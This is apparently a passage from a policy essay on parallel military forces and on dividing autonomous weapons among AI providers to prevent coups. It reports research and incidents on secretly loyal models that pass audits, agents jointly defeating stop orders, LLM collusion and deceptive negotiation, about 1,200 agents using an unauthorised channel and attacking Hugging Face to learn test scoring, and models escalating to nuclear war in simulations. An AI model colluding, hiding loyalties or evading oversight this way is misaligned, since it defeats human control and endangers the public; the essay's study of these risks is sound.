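| Dominican Republic, CEFA, 1963 | Fewer men, far better armed | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Took power without bloodshed |
| Dominican Republic, CEFA, 1965 | The same | No | United States | Yes | Yes | No | Abandoned the ruler, then fought the rebels |
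| South Sudan, guard and recruits, 2013 | Weaker | No | Uganda | Yes | No, apart from the president | Yes, over the recruits | Civil war |
| Iran, Revolutionary Guards | Fewer men, better funded | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No attack; now very powerful |
| Saudi Arabia, National Guard | Similar | No | American trainers | Yes | Until 2017 | No | No attack |
| Russia, Wagner, 2023 | Much weaker | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mutiny; state broke it up |
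| Sudan, Rapid Support Forces, 2023 | Similar, but no aircraft | Yes | United Arab Emirates, which denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Civil war |

Neither proximity to the capital nor relative strength separates the failures from the other cases. Almost every force was near the capital. Niger's guard took power although it was weaker than the army, while the Saudi National Guard was about as strong as the army and did not move against the king. An independent income helped Wagner and the Rapid Support Forces grow, but the Revolutionary Guards also had one and did not turn on the regime.

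A personal commander looks more important. The table has ten forces if CEFA counts once. Six of them took power, mutinied or fought in a civil war, and five of those six had a personal commander. Among the other four, only the Saudi National Guard had one. But even if personal commanders had no bearing on the outcome, assigning six of them to the ten forces at random would produce a split at least this uneven about 12 percent of the time. The table also compares six features. If each independently had a 12 percent chance of producing such a pattern, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.88⁶, or slightly more than half.

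Hindsight adds to the problem, because journalists and scholars look for a commander's personal following once he has rebelled, and they usually find one. Colonel Tévoédjrè may well have a personal following, but few people outside Benin would have asked about it before December 2025.

All three forces that faced a dispute over absorption ended up in a mutiny or a civil war, but quiet absorptions are easy to overlook. Syria turned Rifaat al-Asad's Defense Companies into an ordinary division in 1984 after a standoff but no war, and Russia absorbed Wagner's men in Syria in 2023 without a battle. A fair test would need a list of every attempt to absorb a parallel force, including those not reported abroad.

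The comparison between Niger and Saudi Arabia is more useful than the totals, because both heads of state wanted, or reportedly wanted, to remove a guard commander. King Salman had other forces that could detain Mutaib before the Guard could react, while Bazoum lived in a residence guarded by Tchiani's soldiers.

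## Plans to divide armed force among AI systems, and which lessons apply

Tchiani could seize Niger's president only because his guards obeyed him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that autonomous weapons could let one person stage a coup without persuading anyone to help. Among other safeguards, they propose dividing control of these weapons and using AI from several developers. They list De Bruin's book in their references and thank De Bruin for comments. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent but calls the number "very made up".

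### Threats and safeguards

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state could insist on weapons that obey the head of state's orders, even illegal ones. An insider at an AI provider could build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or body the system is supposed to obey. A hacker could take over weapons already in service. A company or official with far better AI than anyone else could secretly build a private arsenal.

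A secret loyalty could begin long before an army buys the AI systems that carry it. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive orders them to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal, and each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor. Years later, the army buys drones whose software has inherited the loyalty. Inspecting the drones on delivery may not reveal it, because the AI that designed them could also have prepared them to pass inspection.

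Crude versions of secretly loyal AI models already exist. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to favour a particular person or organisation under narrow conditions. Auditors who could test the models only from outside failed to tell them from ordinary ones, and direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for. It is not yet known whether anyone can build a model that decides for itself when and how to help the person or organisation it secretly serves.

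Forethought's main proposals for dividing and limiting control of autonomous weapons are these:

- Several providers should supply the weapons, so that a provider that has subverted its own products cannot carry out a coup with them.
- Different weapons should report to different people. Lower-level officers would each command a small group, and a general could reach a large force only through them.
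- Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act as one, but only on orders that several people have approved. Bigger changes of objective could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.
- Autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch in human hands. It should be hard-coded, so that it works whatever the AI has learned.

Buying weapons from several manufacturers is not enough if they all rely on the same AI. Three drone makers might compete for contracts while using one company's model to design and fly their aircraft, and that company could subvert all three. Forethought therefore wants the weapons to come from several AI projects as well as several manufacturers. This would also help against hackers, because weapons that one AI has designed in a hurry may have a shared failure, meaning the same flaw in supposedly independent systems.

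Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that AI agents may be able to defeat a lawful stop order together even if none of them could do so alone.

A later article, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, suggests capping the autonomous force that any one human can command and restricting weapons to set areas (geofencing). It notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind that directive at any time.

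### Dividing by provider, by commander and by institution

The proposals divide different things, so they protect against different people:

| Division | Example | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| By provider | One general commands drones that run on two companies' AI | A subverted company | The general |
| By commander | Two generals in the same army each command a fleet | Either general acting alone | A president whom both obey, or a deal between the two |
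| By institution | The defence and interior ministries each command a fleet | The head of either ministry acting alone | A deal or a war between the ministries |

Dividing a fleet of AI systems can create something like a rival army only if the parts have different commanders or belong to different institutions. If two providers each supply half the fleet but one general commands both halves, there are no separate leaders to quarrel, and nobody loses a command when the army changes supplier. For the same reason, using two providers offers no protection if the general is the one planning a coup. Requiring several people to approve an order does restrain the general, without dividing the fleet.

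Leaders will probably accept some ways of dividing force more readily than others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the American executive branch has every incentive to catch an AI system that favours its developer, but none to catch one that favours the executive. A president may therefore be willing to buy from three companies but refuse to share command.

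The risks also depend on whether each ministry has its own AI provider. If it does, a subverted company gains control of one ministry's whole fleet, and each company has a stake in its ministry's success. If both ministries use both providers, a subverted company gains only half of each fleet, but neither ministry can fully trust its own weapons.

The United States already buys military AI from several providers, though none of its officials' stated reasons concerns coups, and the models all serve the same department. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the Pentagon had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to work on national security missions. In February 2026 the government blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That May the War Department's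 *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, several of which mainly supply chips or cloud computing. The department said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock" and keep long-term flexibility. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work away from Anthropic, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as calling it a mistake to have relied on one model, which might have fallen behind its competitors. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

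### Which conditions carry over from human forces

The human cases are too few to prove that any one condition makes a parallel force rebel, but there is a plausible reason why each might. Whether a condition also applies to AI systems depends on whether that reason lies in the troops or in their commanders.

A separate chain of command carries over fully to AI systems, because it depends on whose orders the weapons accept. Machines could make it more rigid. Russian units near Rostov waited because they were unsure what Putin wanted, but an autonomous fleet without clear orders will do whatever its designers chose in advance, such as holding its position, returning to base or defending certain buildings. So engineers may decide years beforehand, perhaps without thinking about coups, what happens when two ministers give contradictory orders.

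Machines don't have to be paid, so their controller doesn't need gold mines or looting to keep them in the field. But they do need spare parts, ammunition, electricity, computing power and software updates, and an interior ministry would depend on the treasury and its AI provider for most of these. Its fleet might run down within weeks of a break with the state. That would matter in a war like Sudan's, but not in a coup that is over in a day. An AI provider with its own revenue and factories would be much more independent, and closer to the Rapid Support Forces in its finances than any ministry would be. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a company that has become too powerful, and the chief executive orders its robots to build an army of tiny drones.

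Most of the human forces that rebelled had a commander with a personal following. A drone fleet obeys whoever controls its access codes, which could make commanders easier to remove. King Salman needed other troops to remove Prince Mutaib safely, but a government that can cancel a commander's codes may not need any. If it cannot cancel them, the commander is more secure than Hemedti, because drones, unlike his soldiers, will not defect for money or an amnesty. An AI system's secret loyalty to someone has the same effect, because nobody else can bribe the system to switch sides.

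Even when the forces are machines, people will still resent rivals. Generals will compare their budgets with the interior ministry's, and companies will compete for contracts. Human soldiers may resent an autonomous fleet most of all, since it could replace them. Machines might shorten the most dangerous period, when a new counterweight already angers the army but is still too weak to fight. A government may be able to deploy drones faster than it could recruit and train a guard.

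The controllers of an AI fleet would also still fear its absorption into another force, because they would lose their posts and influence, and their provider might lose its contract. The fleet itself has no career or pension to protect. Only experiments can show whether AI systems would resist replacement on their own account, but far fewer people in an autonomous force than in a human one would have a personal reason to resist.

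A foreign backer could still send a rebel fleet money, weapons and fuel. It could also help in new ways, by lending the fleet computing power or by hiding a loyalty to itself in the software before the fleet enters service. Software updates don't need an airfield, unlike the weapons that the UAE allegedly flew to the Rapid Support Forces, but the fleet would still need to replace any drones it lost.

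Rough equality of strength may be less stable between autonomous forces than between human ones. Sudan's army had aircraft and the Rapid Support Forces had infantry, and neither could quickly acquire what it lacked. A software flaw could disable one of two autonomous fleets entirely, and a better model could put one far ahead overnight. Michael told reporters that the leading AI company changes every month or even every week. If so, every expected upgrade would create a small commitment problem, because a force that is about to fall behind has a reason to act first.

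### A merger between two autonomous fleets

In a hypothetical country, the defence ministry commands a fleet of autonomous drones and ground vehicles that runs on one company's AI. An interior force, under its own commander, has a fleet that runs on another company's AI. Both fleets are based near the capital. The government announces that in six months the ministry will take over all autonomous weapons and use only its current AI provider.

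At first the situation looks like Sudan's. With the numbers from the earlier absorption example, the interior commander can get 0.35 by fighting at once but only 0.10 after a merger. Offering the commander a senior post would not help, because the ministry could withdraw it as soon as it controlled the drones. The interior force's provider may also encourage the commander to resist, because it is about to lose its customer.

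Commanders may expect to lose less in a war fought with machines. If each side expects to lose only 0.05 by fighting instead of 0.10, because it risks drones instead of soldiers, the interior commander can expect 0.40 from a war and will reject any merger that leaves the force with less. Avoiding war then saves the two sides a total of 0.10 instead of 0.20, so a shift in power half as large is enough to make bargaining fail. Civilians in the capital would still die, but the commanders might not count those deaths as losses.

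Speed favours whoever strikes first. A guest on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast says that swarms can react in real time and coordinate on a scale that humans cannot match. If two rival forces had such swarms, a surprise attack could offer so large an advantage that at least one side would break any settlement. There might also be no time to mediate. Burhan and Hemedti were still meeting a week before their war, but two swarms on alert might start fighting over a false alarm and finish before mediators could arrange a call.

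The merger could also take far less time than the multi-year timetables Sudan's generals argued over. A ministry could copy its own AI onto every interior drone in one night, if the hardware allowed it, but all the power would then shift at once. Such a jump is more dangerous when war is less destructive. If war destroys 0.1 of the prize instead of 0.2, the smallest jump that makes war certain in Powell's model falls from 0.25 to about 0.11.

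The government could instead transfer the drones in small batches, which is easier than splitting up battalions whose men know one another. But the ministry would have to be sure that the drones it received no longer obeyed the interior commander, who could have kept a copy of the old software and a hidden way to reinstall it.

A remote off-switch could prevent the war, depending on who holds it. If the ministry could disable the interior fleet nine times out of ten, the interior commander's chance of winning would fall from 0.45 to 0.045, and the commander would do better to accept even a share of 0.10 than to fight. But the interior fleet would then be nearly useless as a counterweight, since anyone who seized the ministry could probably switch it off. The commander would also have a strong reason to disconnect the switch before the merger, and the ministry might treat that as the start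 of a rebellion.

A court with switches for both fleets would be safer. Like the sheriff in Fearon's comparison, it could still punish the ministry after the merger for breaking its promises. This works only if the ministry's technicians leave the switch connected and plotters don't capture the court.

Human soldiers sometimes desert or disobey orders, as junior officers did in Khartoum in 2019. Drones will not do this unless someone designs them to. Both the ministry and the interior commander could therefore threaten attacks that human troops might refuse to carry out, and neither could hope that the other's force would desert.

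The government could reduce the danger by changing one thing at a time. If the interior force's provider kept its contract while command passed to the ministry, the provider would have less reason to back the commander. The government could also require interior officials' approval for any large operation by the merged fleet, and build this rule into the weapons' software. The ministry would find the rule harder to break than a promise, as long as it could not rewrite the software by itself.

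### The case for dividing and the case against

The best reason to divide armed AI systems among providers is the risk of secret loyalties. Someone has to put a secret loyalty into a system, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one person is unlikely to penetrate every leading AI company at once. If each company has an independent 5 percent chance of having been subverted, an army with one provider has a 5 percent chance that all its weapons are secretly disloyal. With two providers, the chance is 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05).

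AI systems from different companies can also check one another before anyone attempts a coup. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that two companies' models could audit each other for secret loyalties. One company's AI could also control a robot that another company's AI could shut down. These arrangements don't need a second army, so they don't create a commander who fears that their force will be absorbed.

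But adding a provider also adds a company that someone might subvert. With two, the chance that someone has subverted at least one rises from 5 percent to 9.75 percent. This is tolerable if the loyal weapons would stop the subverted ones. Davidson points out, however, that a plotter who secretly controls a tenth of the systems could succeed if the other nine-tenths did nothing in the confusion. In that case, a second provider would almost double the risk.

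The companies may not be independent either. If there is a 1 percent chance that one actor has subverted all of them, adding more companies cannot bring the risk of losing every weapon below 1 percent. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also says that one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, leaving no equal to check its work, and that misalignment, in which an AI system acquires goals nobody intended, may affect every company's models at once.

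A more basic objection to dividing force by commander or by institution is that machines may lack the fear of being disbanded that makes human guards resist a coup. If so, only the controller's motive matters, and plotters can probably win over one controller, perhaps with money in a foreign bank, more easily than several thousand guards. In a country with two fleets, a coup might need only two people to agree. The controllers would still have the kind of rivalry that led to war in Sudan, so the government could face many of the dangers of counterbalancing and get little of the protection.

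Many small commands would be safer than two large ones. If each officer approached has a 10 percent chance of reporting the plotters, they have a 90 percent chance of staying undetected after approaching one officer, but only a 12 percent chance after approaching twenty. Requiring many approvals for large operations should have a similar effect. However, both arrangements slow an army down in war, and a leader facing an invasion will be tempted to drop them. Forethought expects safeguards to be weakest in such a crisis, but hopes they will at least deter leaders who would seize power only if it were easy.

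Buying from several providers may also weaken a useful check, because a company can more easily impose limits on a government that cannot replace it. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon's use of many suppliers quietly changes who sets the limits. Forethought hoped that contracts would restrain governments, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But a government with many suppliers can choose the one that asks for the fewest restrictions.

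The Pentagon responds that one company should not decide the rules for the American military. This is reasonable, since nobody elected the company's executives. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) similarly warns that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can narrow a military's choices. But having several suppliers is also convenient for a government that wants to use AI against its own citizens.

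### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

The main alternative to dividing the weapons is to train them to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Forethought notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and thinks this probably prevented something worse. Weapons that follow the law would restrain a head of state, while using several providers would not if all the weapons answered to one command. Lawful weapons also would not give anyone a rival force to defend, as a second fleet would.

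What the law requires in a crisis is hard to specify in advance. Davidson and the AXRP interviewer discuss what an automated American military should do if California declared independence illegally but with broad public support. Whoever trains the weapons will build in some answer to such questions, perhaps without noticing. Forethought considers training AI to follow a committee's interpretation of the law, but points out that the committee could then stage a coup itself. The law may also permit dangerous designs. Davidson thinks it might currently be legal in the United States to program military robots simply to obey the president.

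A weapon trained to obey the law could still have a secret loyalty and behave lawfully in every test. If all the weapons learned the law from the same provider, a mistake in the training would affect every one of them. Law-following weapons therefore still need several providers and independent auditors.

Refusal alone might not stop a coup. If nine-tenths of the weapons refuse to take part, the disloyal tenth may still take the capital. To stop it, the others would have to fight, acting on their own judgement of who the lawful government is. If two fleets judged this differently, a dispute over one order could escalate into civil war before any human had decided to fight.

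Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Under this rule, a loyal fleet could attack rebel drones inside the country, but only human soldiers could fight human rebels. Anyone planning a coup would still have to worry about those soldiers. To rely on the rule, a country would need to keep a human army large enough to defeat a rebellion, so it would lose some of the savings from autonomous weapons.

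## Tests and incidents: whether separate AI systems stay separate

Dividing armed force among AI systems protects a government only if the systems do not all fail together, do not join forces against it and do not start fighting each other by accident. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which language models answer exam questions, run imaginary businesses or play the leaders of imaginary states. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. They also collude in some experiments, though they often betray one another. In simulated crises, they escalate readily.

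### Failing together

In the earlier example, a second AI provider cuts the risk of total failure from 5 percent to 0.25 percent only if the two providers fail independently. Several researchers have tested whether language models make mistakes independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards to count how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 companies mathematics problems without answer choices.

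| Study | Models | Questions | What it counts | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | Two wrong models give the same wrong answer | 42 percent | 13 percent by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | The same | 60 percent | 33 percent by chance |
| Kohli | 9 | 1,000 | Every model is wrong | 5.1 percent | Below 0.1 percent if independent |
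| Chen | 67 | 330 | Every model is wrong | 5.2 percent | 2.1 to 2.3 percent, predicted from pairs of models |

The comparison with chance probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because it assumes that a model without the right answer picks at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. In Kohli's test, the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the items, so nine models that were all "wrong" may have shared a reasonable minority view. Chen's result rests on only 17 problems, so a few badly written ones would change it noticeably. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of shared wrong answers.

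Even so, all three researchers found far more shared failure than one would expect of independent systems. Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes. If *k* models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

independent ones. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

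Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails at once. An army that compared its suppliers two at a time could therefore underestimate the risk that all its weapons share a fault.

The overlap probably has several causes. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a false belief that is common on the internet can end up in all of them. They also use similar designs and training methods. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the agreement rate was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for armies because they will want the best models available.

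A company may also train its model on answers from a competitor's model. The new model then learns the other's mistakes along with its knowledge, and may fail on the same unusual inputs. None of these studies measures how much of the overlap comes from this practice. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A buyer who chose these two models for diversity would have gained almost none.

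Buying from a second company usually helps, but less than simple multiplication suggests. If two systems fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. In the example with two providers, a correlation of 0.26 would raise the chance that both fail from 0.25 percent to about 1.5 percent, or about a third of the original 5 percent risk with one provider.

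The benefit of mixing families was even smaller in the test itself. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for two from different families. How often both models are wrong together depends on each model's error rate as well as on how similar their errors are, so replacing a model with a more accurate one may help as much as adding one from a second company.

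The rule for combining the systems' decisions also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote sometimes overruled a correct minority. If any one system could block an attack, a single dissenter could stop a mistake that most of the others had made. But this rule would also block many justified attacks, and an enemy could paralyse the force by deceiving just one system.

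Exam questions are a poor test of how drones would perform in battle. A drone has to recognise vehicles, navigate and cope with jamming, and drones from two manufacturers may use different sensors as well as different AI. The exam results are more relevant to language models that plan operations or interpret orders. The results may understate the danger from a hacker, because nobody wrote the questions to fool every model at once, whereas a hacker would search for an input that did. They also don't show how likely one person is to plant a secret loyalty in two companies' products, since that depends on people's access to the companies.

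They do bear on Davidson's idea that two companies' models could audit each other. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, it overrated the less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from its own company. An auditor from another company is therefore a better choice, but it may still overlook faults it shares with the model it audits.

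### Joining forces

AI systems might plot together more easily than officers in separate forces, because they can exchange messages instantly if they have a channel and a reason to use it.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept a chance to cheat in four-player games. They offered a model either a private message channel or secret advice on strategy, and told it that using the tool would be unfair to the other players. If the model accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98 percent of the time.

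Many of the proposed alliances between different companies' models failed because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every invitation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 almost always chose Claude as their partner for the secret advice, so only 3 percent of the offers to GPT-4.1 and 5 percent of those to DeepSeek-R1 led to an alliance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1 instead, and 97 percent of its offers led to one. The success of a plot among AI systems, like that of a human plot, may depend on whom the plotters approach.

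But Claude's refusal depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the tools neutrally, it accepted the private channel every time and the advice about half the time. A general planning a coup is unlikely to describe it to AI weapons as unfair. The experiment is weaker evidence of how models would use such tools, because only four small open models went on to play the games with them.

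Pricing experiments give a better idea of which differences prevent collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI agents set prices in a repeated market. The agents could see past prices but received no order to collude. Most were "patient", meaning that their instructions told them to maximise profit over a long period. Two identical patient agents settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level, and changing the group had these effects:

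| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents, one running a larger model than the other | 21 percent |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10 percent |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7 percent |
| One language model and one simpler trial-and-error program | 2 to 8 percent |
| Three patient agents | 36 percent |
| Four patient agents | 11 percent |
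| Five patient agents | 3 percent |

Different aims, different information and a different kind of program all hindered collusion, while a difference in size did not. If armed systems behaved similarly, dividing them among institutions with different duties might do more to prevent collusion than buying a large model from one company and a small one from another. The results for four and five sellers also support having many small commands rather than two large ones, although three sellers charged more than two did. But the main experiments used only DeepSeek models, and the agents could only watch each other's prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that model sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. Oversight reduced the collusion, but urgency could sustain it, which is worrying for systems that would operate in emergencies.

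Models from rival companies make deals with each other but don't always keep them. The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, over all the runs, Opus 5 broke eleven truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

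Each model had instructions to make more money than the others, so it could profit by betraying them. A similar commitment problem makes it hard for an army to buy off a palace guard. But a coup may need only a day of cooperation, whereas a price agreement has to last for months.

Models also differ in how readily they collude. In an earlier round of the same competition, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Andon Labs also found that it used deceptive negotiating tactics that had largely disappeared with Opus 4.8, such as lying to a supplier about a competitor's lower price. An army that had tested two companies' systems together would therefore need to repeat the tests after every major update.

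The experiment closest to mutual auditing is a game in which two agents check each other's work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports 1,325 runs of this game with models from three developers. A rule forbids the agents to approve work without complete evidence, but their messages have to be too short to contain it. They usually earn more by approving the work anyway, which the paper calls collusion when both do it. Once a pair had begun to collude, Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh one from a different company. The new agent always followed the rule at first, but as long as the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

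Cahyono also tried stopping the reward and replacing one agent with a fresh copy of the same model. The new copy never colluded, but the old agent often kept approving unverified work. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, and so did lifting the message limit, which made it possible to follow the rule. This suggests that replacing one suspicious auditor in a mutual audit may achieve little if both auditors still gain by approving each other's systems.

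Ignoring an impossible rule is much closer to two officers signing each other's inspection forms because nobody has time to inspect than it is to plotting a coup. *PROVE* (2026) lists collusion rates in this game from 14 to 85 percent for ten released models, and reports that training reduced another model's rate to 1 percent. The training took place in the game itself, so it may not prevent collusion elsewhere.

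In July 2026 a large group of agents cooperated during an OpenAI test that was not an experiment on collusion. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised channel, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt was one of three people who investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was apparently an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

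These were all one company's agents, so the incident does not show that rival companies' systems would also cooperate. It matters most for plans that divide a fleet among many commanders but run all of it on the same AI. Twenty officers might never discuss a plot while the AI systems under their command found a way to communicate. Separate commands protect against collusion among the officers, but preventing it among the AI systems may also require different providers and physically separate networks.

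### Fighting by accident

AI systems that never conspire could still fight if one misreads another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in simulated crises, over 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model knew about the change.

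All three models threatened to use nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and they often went further:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 14 percent |

These percentages are imprecise, because each model filled only 14 of the 42 places in the games, so a single game changes a model's rate by about 7 percentage points. It is more striking that no model ever chose one of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

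All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. The same accidents would have done much less harm early in a crisis. Two armed fleets in one capital would therefore be safer if they normally kept their weapons unloaded or their drones on the ground, so that a single error could not start a battle.

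GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in every one, compared with 17 percent of its open-ended games. Claude's peak level of escalation was about the same in both kinds of game. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The contract order that preceded Wagner's march set a deadline too, and a government that gives an autonomous force six months to submit to a merger may create similar pressure.

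The models also misjudged one another. Claude was reliable in small matters but often went further than it had announced once a crisis became nuclear. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but it was deliberate. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. So although using AI systems from different companies makes shared failure and collusion somewhat less likely, it may also make the systems worse at predicting each other.

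Payne's models were playing a game, and the script described the leader of one of the two states as willing to take risks, so some of the aggression may have been role-play. The tournament had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The companies have since released newer models. The results are a reason not to let a language model decide alone whether to escalate, and to distrust its advice under time pressure, but they can't be used to calculate the probability that two drone fleets would go to war.

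A drone fleet would probably follow narrower rules than an imaginary president, and its main danger may be false alarms. Suppose two fleets guard the same capital, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of mistaking something harmless for an attack and opening fire. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 1 − 0.9999^7300, or about 52 percent. If an officer must confirm every decision to fire and catches 99 of every 100 false alarms, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent.

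These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare error becomes likely when two forces stay on alert for years. They also depend on the fleets making mistakes independently. If both run on similar AI, each could mistake the same flock of birds or burst of radio interference for an attack by the other. The officers would then have to stop two fleets at once, while reports from each side seemed to support the other's alarm. The confirmation step also takes time, so a commander who fears a surprise attack has a reason to switch it off during a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous.
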